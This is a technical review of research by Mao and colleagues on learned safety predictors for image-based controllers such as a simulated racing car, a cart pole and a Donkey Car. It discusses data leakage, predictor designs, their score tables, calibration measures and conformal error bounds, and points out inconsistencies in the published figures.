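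Memorising could greatly inflate a predictor's accuracy. In the example of a car that leaves the road once every 500 steps, a program that looks up the label of a neighbouring window would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. It would be just as accurate at a horizon of 200 steps as at 20, because it copies labels instead of predicting them.

Whether this happened in the tests by Mao and colleagues depends on what a sample is. In the 2025 paper, they state that each sample comes from an independent run, and their statistical guarantee relies on this. If so, a random split is sound, but the racing car would need 420,000 separate runs. At 195 frames each, enough for 15 images and a horizon of 180 steps, that comes to 455 hours of simulated driving, 195 times as much as if each frame of continuous driving supplied one sample. A fast simulator could produce that much. Each run would also need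 a warm-up of random length, because otherwise every window would show the car pulling away from the start.

The 2023 paper defines a sample only as a window ending at some time i, which fits either reading. Both papers link to released code, which anyone reusing the data should check to see whether windows from one run can end up in different sets.

In the 2023 tests, the best F1 score for the racing car fell from about 97 per cent at 20 steps to about 72 per cent at 200, leaving aside the predictor with the undefined FPRs. A network that had fully exploited overlapping windows would have kept its score at long horizons, so the drop is indirect evidence that either there was no overlap or the networks made limited use of it. A smaller amount of leakage could still have inflated the scores, especially for networks with more capacity to memorise, which would distort comparisons between predictor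 designs.

Splitting the data by run prevents this leakage, because all windows from one run go into the same set. This is especially important for the racing car, where splitting windows at random puts the same track in both training and test data and removes the advantage of random tracks. A tester could also measure the leakage by training the same network on each kind of split and comparing the scores.

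Splitting by run makes the data look smaller, because the margin of error depends more on the number of runs than on the number of windows. If each run lasts 1,000 frames, 60,000 test windows come from only 60 runs. With data from several controllers, a tester can also keep all of one controller's runs for the test, to check whether a predictor trained on the other controllers works on a new one.

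### Forecast images

So far every label has come from a recorded state, but composite predictors need labels for forecast images. These predictors first forecast the image at step k, and an evaluator then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. An evaluator trained on real frames is very accurate on other real frames (99.7 per cent for the racing car), but it may misclassify distorted forecasts, some of which even have inverted colours. Training the evaluator to handle them would require labelled forecasts. Because a network generates these images, they have no underlying state from which to read φ.

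When the evaluator is trained separately from the forecaster, it is meant to judge what the forecast image shows, so the real state at step k is the wrong source for its label. Suppose the forecast shows the car on the road, but the car actually ended up on the grass. Using the real outcome would train the evaluator to call a picture of a safe car unsafe. The evaluator might learn to correct for the forecaster's habitual errors this way, and Mao and colleagues do suggest training the two together in future work.

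In the 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues tried two solutions to the problem. In one, they trained an evaluator on real, labelled frames after randomly changing their brightness, inverting them and blurring them, hoping the altered frames would resemble forecasts. The other needed no training, at least for the racing car. The car always appears at the same place in the image, so a short program can cut out a small area around it and average its pixel values. The road is normally darker than its surroundings in the grey image, so a dark patch means the car is on the road and a light one means it is off.

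This rule would give the opposite result on images with inverted colours. The program therefore also uses the median pixel value of the whole image to check whether the road is lighter than the background, and reverses the rule if it is.

The pixel rule takes little compute, is easy to understand, and doesn't depend on fine detail that a forecast may have lost. A tester can also check it on real frames, where the simulator supplies the true label. The rule is least reliable at the edge of the track, where a correct answer matters most, because the patch there is part road and part grass and a little blur can shift the average either way.

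A larger objection is that the rule works only for this one game. It requires a camera that keeps the car in a fixed place and a road that differs clearly in brightness from everything around it. The Donkey Car's forward-looking camera, by contrast, doesn't show what is under the wheels. Mao and colleagues accept that such evaluators can take a lot of work for each new system, but reply that the designer doesn't have to build a state representation or a model of the dynamics. That seems fair about the effort involved, but a composite predictor with this evaluator is still only partly learned, because a person wrote the rule that decides what counts as safe. A good score for it is therefore weak evidence about tasks where nobody can write such a rule.

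### Labelling by hand

For the 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues had people label some of the forecasts. One test set contains 500 heavily distorted forecasts, and another contains 500 forecasts, some ordinary and some distorted. This is enough to compare evaluators roughly. If half the forecasts in a set are unsafe, a measured FPR of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The labels record what a person thinks the picture shows. That is the right standard for an evaluator, but it does not show whether the forecast was correct.

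The Donkey Car needed far more manual work. People spent 5 to 10 hours on its 10,000 or so images, including rounds of correction, which is about 2 to 4 seconds per image. At that pace, 420,000 images, the number of samples for the simulated racing car, would take 210 to 420 hours, or about 5 to 10 weeks of full-time work. The Donkey Car's camera may produce 10,000 images in about eight minutes, if it runs at the 21 frames per second that Stocco and colleagues measured on their Donkey Car.

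Changing the horizon does not require new labels. A person judges each image once, and the label for a window is the judgement on the image k steps later. For continuous video, it is quicker to mark only the moments when the car crosses the lane boundary and let a program label the frames between them. Mao and colleagues point to other ways to reduce the work, such as having people label only the images most useful for training the predictor, or writing simple programs that assign labels automatically.

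Labelling images by hand is slow, and people also make mistakes. These will tend to cluster near the lane boundary, because a forward-looking camera makes the car's exact position hard to see there. If labellers get 5 per cent of the test images wrong, a perfect predictor would appear to be only 95 per cent accurate. The simulated tasks avoid this problem because the simulator gives the car's position to within a fraction of a pixel.

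## Predictor designs and how they scored

Suppose a predictor receives frames 101 to 115 of a racing-car run and has to predict whether the car will be on the track at frame 175. Its input is 15 grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 61,440 numbers. Mao and colleagues compared two kinds of predictor for this task. Composite predictors forecast frame 175, or a compressed version of it, and then use the forecast to determine whether the car will be on the track. A *monolithic* predictor produces the answer from the input frames without forecasting the image.

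### Straight from images to an answer

The simplest monolithic predictor is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans an image with small filters that respond to patterns such as edges. In the 2023 tests it had two layers of filters, followed by three ordinary layers that reduce 2,704 filter responses to two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". A softmax step then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The published layer table has only one input channel, so the network apparently receives only frame 115, not the 14 frames before it. The missing frames matter less for the racing car, because the strip at the bottom of the picture displays the speed.

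The training loss is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the network gives the car a 0.8 chance of being safe, the loss is 0.22 when the car is safe and 1.61 when it is not. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true chances, so this design trains the network to estimate the chance of safety directly. However, the network has to learn everything about motion and control from yes-or-no labels.

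The monolithic latent predictor first compresses each image with a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent states instead of a single state. Each image becomes 32 numbers, so the window of 15 images becomes 480. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the 15 latent states in order, along with the controller's commands if the data include them, and updates a memory of 256 numbers at each step. A final layer turns the memory into the two scores. The loss is again cross-entropy.

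The VAE has its own loss, which is the weighted sum

L = L_recon + λ₁ L_latent + λ₂ L_safety.

L_recon is the mean squared difference between the original image and its reconstruction. L_latent keeps the latent states close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that neighbouring states decode to similar pictures. L_safety penalises the VAE when an evaluator misjudges the reconstructed image, which should stop the compression from discarding details that matter for safety. Mao and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 4,096, the number of pixels.

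Adding the safety term to the compression did not improve accuracy, which was 96.7 per cent with the term and 96.8 per cent without it on the racing car, and 97.2 and 97.6 per cent on the cart pole. These results don't support the researchers' claim that "safety-informed" compression explains part of the latent predictors' success. If latent predictors do better, it is probably because 480 numbers are easier to learn from than 61,440.

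### Forecasting before judging

At frame 115, a composite image predictor has to generate frame 175. Mao and colleagues used a convolutional LSTM, whose memory is laid out like an image, and trained it to match the real future frame pixel by pixel. The network has to learn how the car moves, what the controller will do over the next 60 steps and how the result will look from above. It can't predict everything in the frame, because the tracks are random and a stretch of road still outside the picture at frame 115 may be under the car at frame 175.

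The composite latent predictor forecasts in the compressed space. In the 2023 version, the encoder turns the window into 15 latent states, an LSTM forecasts the latent state at frame 175, the decoder turns that forecast back into an image, and a CNN or the pixel rule evaluates the image. The LSTM's loss is the mean squared error between its forecast and the latent state of the real future frame. The LSTM has to predict only 32 numbers, but the evaluator still depends on the quality of the decoded image.

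When the future is uncertain, the forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the possible futures, which can look safe even if all of them are unsafe. Suppose the images fit two equally likely outcomes, with the pole leaning 10 degrees to the left or 10 degrees to the right. Both are unsafe, so the chance of safety is 0. If one of the latent numbers tracks the angle, the average forecast is an upright pole, and even a perfect evaluator will classify it as safe. A monolithic predictor avoids this problem because it averages the safety labels instead of the states.

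The original 2018 world model forecasts several possible latent states and a probability for each. Mao and colleagues seem to have tried such a forecaster, which their tables call "md-LSTM", but its results are hard to use. It has undefined false positive rates on the racing car, and some of its F1 scores on the cart pole are higher than its listed false positive rates would allow on balanced data.

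A forecast computed from the window cannot contain more information about safety than the window does, so a monolithic predictor should do at least as well as a composite one, given unlimited data and a large enough network. The case for composite predictors therefore has to rest on learning from limited data. A latent forecaster learns from 32 target numbers per training example instead of one label, and it can train on unlabeled recordings. Composite predictors are also easier to adapt. A monolithic predictor must be completely retrained for every new horizon, while a forecaster that advances one step at a time can run for longer. A new definition of safety requires only a new evaluator.

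### Predicting when the failure will come

A *flexible-horizon* predictor, which outputs the time until the first violation, would also cover every horizon at once. It would predict whether the machine stays safe at every step up to k, which is a stricter condition. These predictors did poorly in both papers' tests. In the 2024 conference version, Mao and colleagues report that the networks failed to train, and they publish no scores.

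The flexible-horizon networks likely failed for other reasons besides the complexity of their output. A run that ends without a violation has no time to use as a label, because all we know is that the time is longer than the recording. And if a car is equally likely to leave the road in 20 steps or get round the bend and last another 400, a network trained on squared error will predict 210, which is wrong in both cases. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until death or breakdown, usually avoids these problems by predicting for each step j the chance h(j) of failing at that step after surviving until then. The chance of lasting k steps is the product (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2))…(1 − h(k)), and an unfinished run still contributes every step it survived. The networks' failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the timing of violations is predictable.

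### Alarms for unfamiliar images

All of these designs need examples of failure. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, described a monitor called SelfOracle that needs none. Its autoencoder trains only on images from normal driving, so it should reconstruct familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The warning signal is the mean squared reconstruction error over all W × H pixels and C colour channels,

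d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²,

where x is the camera image and x′ its reconstruction. Some versions of SelfOracle reconstruct the current frame from the frames before it, which makes them sensitive to unusual motion as well as unusual scenery.

SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. It then sets the alarm threshold at the value that normal errors exceed with some small probability, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. At 21 images a second, those settings would mean a false alarm about every 48 seconds or every 8 minutes if each frame counted separately. SelfOracle also tracks the trend of the errors so that it can warn while they are still rising.

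Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, to which they had added rain, snow and a cycle of day and night. In 72 simulations it anticipated 77 per cent of the crashes and road departures, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions. These are good figures for a method trained without examples of crashes, but the test suited it because the failures came from weather that was missing from the training data. Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is, so it is a good guide to danger only where unfamiliarity and danger occur together. A racing car that enters an ordinary bend too fast on a clear track produces familiar images until it leaves the road, and a harmless change in the light can raise the error.

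Mao and colleagues object that such scores make little use of how controller and machine behave together. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes the narrower criticism that SelfOracle has no access to the driving network and is linked to it only by their shared training data. A driving network can handle an odd-looking scene well or a familiar one badly, and the autoencoder cannot detect either case. ThirdEye, a later monitor, therefore uses maps of which parts of the image most influenced the driving network. The 2024 paper uses the driving network's own uncertainty, which one can estimate, for example, by training several copies and measuring how much their outputs disagree. Mao and colleagues' score tables include no monitor of this kind, so there is no direct comparison on the racing car or the cart pole.

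### The 2023 scores

The table gives the racing-car scores from the online version of the 2023 paper, as F1 score / false positive rate (FPR) in per cent. "One controller" means that Mao and colleagues trained and tested each predictor on a single controller, then averaged the results over controllers. "Mixed" means that the training data can combine several controllers and include their commands. The composite rows appear to use the trained evaluator rather than the pixel rule.

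| Predictor | k = 20 | k = 60 | k = 120 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic latent, one controller | 96.7 / 3.4 | 87.8 / 17.7 | 79.2 / 33.9 | 72.3 / 37.8 |
| Monolithic latent, mixed | 96.6 / 4.2 | 86.2 / 22.0 | 78.9 / 33.4 | 69.7 / 30.8 |
| Monolithic image, one controller | 92.3 / 9.1 | 83.3 / 24.6 | 77.3 / 36.3 | 72.0 / 40.4 |
| Monolithic image, mixed | 92.6 / 9.6 | 82.4 / 25.9 | 72.9 / 33.4 | 68.6 / 27.8 |
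| Composite latent, one controller | 92.8 / 11.1 | 74.9 / 29.7 | 47.3 / 21.0 | 35.9 / 18.2 |
| Composite latent, mixed | 94.5 / 35.3 | 68.9 / 72.7 | 61.3 / 72.4 | 51.9 / 68.3 |
| Composite image, one controller | 6.7 / 0.6 | 6.7 / 1.4 | 6.3 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 3.0 |

Monolithic predictors did better than composite ones at long horizons. Mao and colleagues had expected the reverse, because knowing how the car moves should help most there. At 200 steps, the latent LSTMs for a single controller scored 72.3 as monolithic predictors and 35.9 as composite ones. On the cart pole the gap appeared much sooner. At 12 steps, about a quarter of a second, the monolithic predictor scored 99.5 and the composite one 29.3.

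Since a constant answer of "safe" already scores 66.7 on balanced data, F1 is easier to interpret together with the FPR. If half of the test cases are safe, the share t of safe cases that a predictor recognises is

t = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1).

At 200 steps, the monolithic latent predictor recognises about 78 per cent of safe cases and wrongly passes 38 per cent of unsafe ones, which is mediocre but clearly better than guessing. The composite latent predictor recognises 26 per cent of safe cases and passes 18 per cent of unsafe ones, so it raises an alarm in most cases, safe or unsafe.

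This matters for the one advantage Mao and colleagues found in composite predictors, a lower FPR on the racing car. They suggest that a lower FPR may be desirable where safety is critical. That holds if the predictor still recognises most safe cases, but the composite image predictor reaches its 3 per cent FPR at 200 steps by calling nearly everything unsafe, including about 97 per cent of safe cases.

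The evaluator can push a composite predictor to the other extreme, where it labels most cases safe. With what seems to be the pixel rule, the single-controller composite latent predictor reaches an F1 of 60.2 at 200 steps instead of 35.9, but only because it labels more cases safe. It gives that label to about 81 per cent of safe cases and 87.7 per cent of unsafe ones (the FPR).

Some of the composite scores should be treated with caution. The mixed composite latent predictor at 20 steps is listed with an F1 of 94.5 and an FPR of 35.3 per cent, a combination that is impossible on balanced data. The results behind the averages also vary widely. The average of 35.9 has a standard deviation of 25.8, which reflects different controllers and resampling.

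### One controller or several

Mao and colleagues also expected single-controller predictors to do better, because they have less variety to learn. But monolithic predictors trained on mixed data had a slightly lower FPR and no significant difference in F1. Mao and colleagues concluded that training on mixed data makes a predictor more versatile with virtually no loss in performance.

On the cart pole the difference in FPR is large. At 27 steps the monolithic latent predictor has an FPR of 20.8 per cent with data from one controller and 1.2 per cent with mixed data, while the F1 scores are almost the same, at 86.7 and 85.3. By the formula above, the single-controller predictors recognise about 92 per cent of safe cases and the mixed one about 75 per cent. Subtracting the FPR from these rates gives 0.72 and 0.74, so the two kinds of predictor separate safe from unsafe cases about equally well,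 but the mixed one is more cautious. Raising the threshold for "safe" on a single-controller predictor would probably achieve most of the same reduction in FPR.

The general finding still seems right, and it is useful because it could avoid the need to train a new predictor after every controller update. But it is weaker than the name "controller-independent" suggests. The predictor receives the controller's past commands, while safety at step k depends on its future ones. With 15 frames, it must infer how the controller will drive for the next 4 seconds from 0.3 seconds of behaviour. This hardly matters if the controllers in the data drive alike. The comparison of mixed with single-controller training doesn't include the harder test of predicting for a controller absent from the training data.

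### The 2025 scores

Mao and colleagues added more elaborate networks for the 2025 paper. A *bidirectional* LSTM (BiLSTM) reads the window forwards and backwards. A Transformer lets each time step draw directly on every other step in the window. A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) describes an image with entries from a learned codebook instead of freely varying numbers, and the "VQ-Transformer" combines it with a Transformer forecaster. This time they conclude that composite predictors outperform monolithic ones. The table again gives F1 / FPR in per cent, for all three racing-car horizons and the longest horizon of each other task.

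| Predictor | Racing car, k = 60 | Racing car, k = 120 | Racing car, k = 180 | Cart pole, k = 30 | Donkey Car, k = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic CNN | 88.0 / 27.3 | 79.5 / 39.5 | 73.8 / 54.1 | 95.2 / 34.4 | 77.2 / 42.8 |
| Monolithic LSTM | 87.9 / 26.6 | 80.5 / 35.3 | 75.0 / 44.6 | 85.7 / 36.4 | 69.9 / 38.7 |
| Monolithic BiLSTM | 86.9 / 26.7 | 80.2 / 36.4 | 75.1 / 45.3 | 86.8 / 35.9 | 72.3 / 47.5 |
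| Monolithic Transformer | 87.3 / 25.5 | 80.9 / 36.8 | 74.6 / 42.8 | 87.2 / 37.3 | 73.3 / 40.3 |
| Composite LSTM | 86.0 / 16.8 | 73.7 / 24.0 | 73.6 / 35.4 | 87.5 / 39.5 | 76.2 / 36.7 |
| Composite BiLSTM | 90.2 / 28.6 | 78.9 / 30.7 | 61.5 / 34.3 | 87.0 / 46.3 | 76.7 / 40.4 |
| Composite Transformer | 83.8 / 17.1 | 76.6 / 26.6 | 70.2 / 35.7 | 95.2 / 31.3 | 74.6 / 47.9 |
| Composite VQ-Transformer | 94.6 / 18.2 | 89.4 / 27.0 | 79.0 / 35.7 | 88.2 / 28.3 | 77.2 / 41.9 |

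On the racing car at 180 steps, the VQ-Transformer is the only composite predictor with a higher F1 than the best monolithic one, 79.0 against 75.1. The other three score lower than every monolithic predictor. All four composite predictors have a lower FPR, 34 to 36 per cent against 43 to 54 per cent, but for some of them this is again largely because they raise more alarms. If half of the cases at this horizon are safe, the composite BiLSTM recognises 60 per cent of them, while the monolithic BiLSTM recognises 87 per cent. The VQ-Transformer recognises 89 per cent, so it improves both the FPR and the recognition of safe cases.

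Mao and colleagues also write that monolithic predictors degrade faster than composite ones as the horizon grows, which is true for the Donkey Car but not for the racing car. Between 60 and 180 steps on the racing car, the monolithic predictors lose 13 points of F1 on average and the composite ones lose 18. Between 30 and 90 steps on the Donkey Car, the monolithic predictors lose 13 points and the composite ones lose 10.

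At the longest horizons of the other two tasks, the best composite and the best monolithic predictor tie, at 95.21 on the cart pole and 77.18 on the Donkey Car. These ties are suspicious because at all six horizons that the paper lists for these two tasks, the monolithic CNN has the same F1 to two decimal places as at least one other network, usually with a different FPR. A mistake in preparing the table is more likely than six coincidences. Across all three tasks, the best composite predictor beats the best monolithic one at four of the nine combinations of task and horizon, ties at four and loses at one, but it wins at eight if the CNN is excluded. The table may therefore understate the case for composite predictors, and it would be worth rerunning the CNN before relying on these results.

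Comparing only networks of the same type leaves out that row. Across LSTMs, BiLSTMs and Transformers, the composite version has the higher F1 in 17 of 27 comparisons. On the racing car, the task on which the VQ-Transformer does best, it has the higher F1 in only 1 of 9.

### What changed between the papers

The paper's explanation for the new networks' success is doubtful. Mao and colleagues report that attention, the mechanism in Transformers, consistently improved F1 and FPR at all horizons. Yet the plain composite Transformer has a higher F1 than the composite LSTM in only two of nine cases. On the racing car, the improvement appears when the codebook is added to the Transformer. The table has no LSTM with a codebook, so we can't tell whether the codebook alone would have been enough. It might help by replacing a slightly wrong forecast with the nearest valid entry, whereas small errors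 in ordinary latent states can accumulate.

The evaluators also changed. In the 2024 conference version, Mao and colleagues reported that evaluators working directly on latent states did particularly badly, which they took as evidence that those states had lost information about safety. In the 2025 paper, a latent evaluator reaches an F1 of 98.8 on ordinary racing-car images, close to the image evaluator's 99.6. With such an evaluator, a composite predictor can judge the forecast without first decoding it into a distorted image.

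The test data also seem to have changed. On balanced data, a predictor with an FPR of 18.2 per cent can't have an F1 above 91.7 even if it recognises every safe case, but the VQ-Transformer has 94.6 at 60 steps, so most of the test cases at that horizon must be safe. The imbalance is severe on the cart pole, where the composite Transformer's scores at 20 steps, an F1 of 98.9 with an FPR of 30.9 per cent, are possible only if at least 93 per cent of the cases are safe. A predictor that always answered "safe" would then get an F1 of about 96.6, higher than any of the four monolithic predictors at that horizon (91.4 to 94.5), so an F1 in the nineties on this task is hard to interpret without the FPR.

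For the racing car, the calibration errors of the monolithic CNN, the monolithic LSTM and the composite LSTM in the 2025 paper match those of the mixed-data predictors from 2023 to the last decimal, before and after correction. Either these are the same trained networks or the numbers were copied across. But at 180 steps, the composite LSTM's F1 rose from 54.2 in 2023 to 73.6 in 2025 and its FPR fell from 68.4 to 35.4 per cent, while the monolithic LSTM's FPR rose from 31.8 to 44.6 per cent. A different balance of test cases could explain the rise in F1 but not the changes in FPR. A new evaluator could explain the composite predictor's improvement but not the monolithic one's decline, since the monolithic predictor has no separate evaluator.

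When the composite predictors did worse in 2023, Mao and colleagues attributed it to the difficulty of learning coherent long-term latent dynamics. They gave the same explanation, in nearly the same words, when the monolithic predictors did worse in 2025, so that explanation doesn't help predict which design will do better in another test.

The 2023 result was mainly about one kind of composite predictor, an ordinary VAE with a single-layer LSTM and an evaluator that had to judge decoded images. This predictor lost, but that does not show that forecasting first is the worse design. The 2025 conclusion about the racing car has the same weakness because it depends on the VQ-Transformer. A fairer comparison would pair networks of the same type and size, score them on the same test cases and train each one several times. The 2025 table gives no spread between training runs or controllers. In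 2023, the monolithic latent predictor's F1 at 180 steps had a standard deviation of 6 points, more than the VQ-Transformer's 3.9-point lead at that horizon.

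## Safety probabilities and their statistical guarantee

F1 scores and false positive rates measure a predictor's yes-or-no answers, each of which is based on a number between 0 and 1. That number is more useful for deciding when to switch to a fallback controller. A car with a 0.95 chance of staying on the road and a car with a 0.55 chance both count as "safe", but only the first can be left under its current controller. The raw number from a neural network is usually not a reliable probability, though, so it needs a correction and some measure of the error that may remain.

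### From a score to a probability

If a predictor's score is a for "safe" and b for "unsafe", softmax gives a safety probability of eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is 0.88 if a is 2 and b is 0. The formula does not ensure that 88 per cent of such cases end safely. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further by pushing the two scores apart, and its probabilities on new data then tend to be too extreme. Mao and colleagues found this pattern in most of their predictors, with outputs above 0.5 too high and outputs below 0.5 too low.

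*Post-hoc recalibration* learns a correction from held-out data without changing the network. Mao and colleagues tried seven methods and kept the one with the smallest calibration error. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides both scores by the same constant. Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and an ensemble of closely related corrections worked best for the cart pole and the Donkey Car.

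Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that fits the observed outcomes with the smallest squared error.

| Raw output | Share that ended safely | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns their average to both. A car with a raw output of 0.95 now gets a safety chance of 0.81. The correction also undoes the distortion from training on balanced classes, as long as the calibration data have the same mix of safe and unsafe cases as the data the predictor sees in use.

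Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring outputs but can't reverse their order. If the network gives a higher output to a car that is about to crash than to one that is safe, isotonic regression can't put them in the correct order.

### Measuring calibration

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts n predictions into Q bins by their value and compares each bin's average prediction with what happened:

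ECE = Σⱼ (|Bⱼ| / n) · |acc(Bⱼ) − conf(Bⱼ)|.

Here |Bⱼ| is the number of cases in bin j, conf(Bⱼ) is their mean predicted chance of safety, and acc(Bⱼ) is the share that ended safely. If half of all cases are in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.90 and a safe share of 0.80, and the other half are in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.30 and a safe share of 0.34, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07.

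The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each predicted chance p̂ᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both measures. The table shows the ECE before and after recalibration for some of the predictors in the 2025 paper.

| Predictor | Task and horizon | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
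| Monolithic CNN | Racing car, k = 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Monolithic LSTM | Racing car, k = 180 | 0.168 | 0.012 |
| Monolithic CNN | Cart pole, k = 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Monolithic CNN | Donkey Car, k = 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Composite VQ-Transformer | Donkey Car, k = 90 | 0.221 | 0.146 |
| Monolithic LSTM | Donkey Car, k = 60 | 0.210 | 0.197 |

On the racing car, recalibration reduces the CNN's average error from 14 percentage points to less than 1. The improvement on the cart pole looks even larger, but the starting value of 0.739 is suspicious. An error that large would mean that nearly half or more of the CNN's yes-or-no answers were wrong, but its F1 score is 95.2 per cent.

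Recalibration barely improves the LSTM's probabilities on the Donkey Car, which are still off by about 20 points on average. The small number of labelled images may be part of the reason. But even 1,000 independent calibration cases should bring the average error down to a few points if the test cases resemble them. The calibration and test images may have differed, but that would not by itself explain why the CNN did so much better on the same task.

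The Brier scores in the 2025 paper are less trustworthy than the ECEs. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE, because the mean squared error in a bin is at least the square of the mean error. An ECE of 0.739 therefore requires a Brier score of at least 0.546, but the paper lists 0.190. Several other entries also violate this bound. The 2023 paper's Brier scores for the monolithic predictors don't, so they are better to use.

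### Calibrated but still uninformative

Two predictors can both have an ECE of zero but differ in how many unsafe cases they label safe. For example, on test data in which half the cases are safe, one predictor might output 0.6 for half of the cases, of which 60 per cent end safely, and 0.4 for the rest, of which 40 per cent do. Another might output 0.99 for half of the cases and 0.01 for the rest, again exactly matching the share that end safely. If any output above 0.5 counts as "safe", the first predictor labels 40 per cent of the unsafe cases safe and the second labels 1 per cent of them safe.

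The Brier score can tell them apart (0.24 for the first and 0.0099 for the second). If all outputs in a bin are equal and r is the overall share of safe cases, it splits into three parts:

Brier = Σⱼ (|Bⱼ|/n)(conf(Bⱼ) − acc(Bⱼ))² − Σⱼ (|Bⱼ|/n)(acc(Bⱼ) − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first part of the Brier score is calibration error, which recalibration can remove. The second measures how well the predictor separates cases, based on how much the share of safe cases varies from bin to bin. Recalibration does not improve this part. The third depends only on the data and equals 0.25 when half the cases are safe, which is also the total score of a predictor that always outputs 0.5.

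The racing-car CNN also shows that a well-calibrated predictor can be inaccurate. In the 2023 results for mixed controllers, its ECE after recalibration was excellent at both 20 steps (0.004) and 180 steps (0.009), but its Brier score rose from 0.031 to 0.178. If the test data were balanced, the CNN removed 87 per cent of the uncertainty at 20 steps and only 29 per cent at 180. The 2025 paper lists a false positive rate of 54 per cent for the monolithic CNN at 180 steps, which means it classified more than half of the unsafe cases as safe despite nearly perfect calibration.

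The ECE stays low as the horizon grows while the F1 score falls, but it would stay just as low for a predictor that always outputs the overall share of safe cases. This weakens Mao and colleagues' conclusion that it is better to predict safety probabilities than safety labels because calibrated probabilities are easier to predict over long horizons. A better argument for probabilities is that users can see from a value of 0.6 how uncertain the prediction is, which they can't see from the label "safe".

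### The conformal algorithm

An ECE is an average over one test set, but the formal problem requires an upper bound. Mao and colleagues get that bound with conformal prediction, which ranks the held-out errors by size and uses one of the largest as the bound. The calculation below uses the racing-car settings from the 2023 paper and an allowed failure rate α of 0.05.

1. Sort the 60,000 validation cases by predicted safety chance and cut them into Q = 10 bins of 6,000 cases each.
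2. Draw N = 1,000 cases at random from one bin, putting each case back before drawing the next.
3. Calculate the mean predicted chance of these 1,000 cases and the share that actually ended safely, and write down the gap between the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are M = 200 gaps, and sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
5. Use the gap at position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191 as the bound c for this bin.

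Putting the same number of cases in each bin guarantees that every bin has plenty. If the bins had equal width instead, a predictor that rarely outputs values between 0.4 and 0.5 would leave the bin for that range almost empty.

The 191st position comes from a symmetry argument. If someone drew a 201st sample in the same way, its gap would be equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The chance that this new gap is no larger than the 191st is therefore at least 191/201, or 95.02 per cent. The 190th gap would give only 94.5 per cent. For the cart pole, where N and M are both 100, the same calculation gives the 96th smallest gap.

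Suppose the predictions in one bin average 0.84 and 82 per cent of its cases end safely. The gaps centre on 0.02 and vary by about 0.012 from sample to sample, so the 191st smallest gap is about 0.04. A new image with a predicted chance of 0.84 falls into this bin, so its reported range is 0.80 to 0.88.

The definition that precedes the algorithm in the 2025 paper calculates the safe share from the predictor's own labels instead of the true outcomes. This must be a mistake, because it would compare the predictor with itself, so implementations should follow the algorithm.

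### Coverage and width

Mao and colleagues then checked how often the calibration errors on test data stayed within the bounds.

| | Racing car | Cart pole | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors within the bound | 96.2% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| Mean bound | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.063 |

All three averages exceed the 95 per cent target. The standard deviations are between 4 and 6 percentage points, so some individual results probably fall below the target.

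The 2023 paper gives a mean bound of 0.092 for the racing car, averaged over six designs, but hardly any of them has a bound close to that. The four monolithic designs average about 0.016 and the two composite ones about 0.245. A predicted chance of 0.70 therefore becomes a range of roughly 0.68 to 0.72 for a monolithic predictor and 0.46 to 0.95 for a composite one. At 200 steps, the composite predictor trained on a single controller has a bound of 0.41, which makes the range nearly useless. The 2025 paper repeats the racing-car and cart-pole means unchanged, so these means probably don't include its newer networks.

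These bounds also cast doubt on the best ECEs in the tables. After recalibration, the composite LSTM for mixed controllers has an ECE of only 0.0007 at 180 steps, lower than that of any monolithic predictor at that horizon. But its mean bound is 0.33, and its Brier score is 0.34, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. A predictor with almost no calibration error can't have a bound or a Brier score that high. The bounds and the Brier score are consistent with each other and with this predictor's poor F1 score, so the ECE is most likely wrong.

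### What the bound guarantees

The theorem says that for a new sample of N cases drawn from the same bin,

P(|mean predicted chance − share that ended safely| ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee concerns the average error of a group of cases from the validation data used to produce c. Mao and colleagues note that it is relative to the binned dataset. But the theorem doesn't support their further claim that the range around a prediction contains the true probability of safety in a fraction 1 − α of cases.

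Suppose a predictor outputs 0.8 for every case in a bin, but half the cases have a true safety chance of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, and the predictor can't distinguish the two groups. The average true chance is also 0.8, so the bound is about 0.025, giving a range of 0.775 to 0.825. That range is wrong for every case in the bin. More data wouldn't reveal the problem, because each window of images occurs about once, and a single outcome can't show whether the chance was 0.6 or 1.0.

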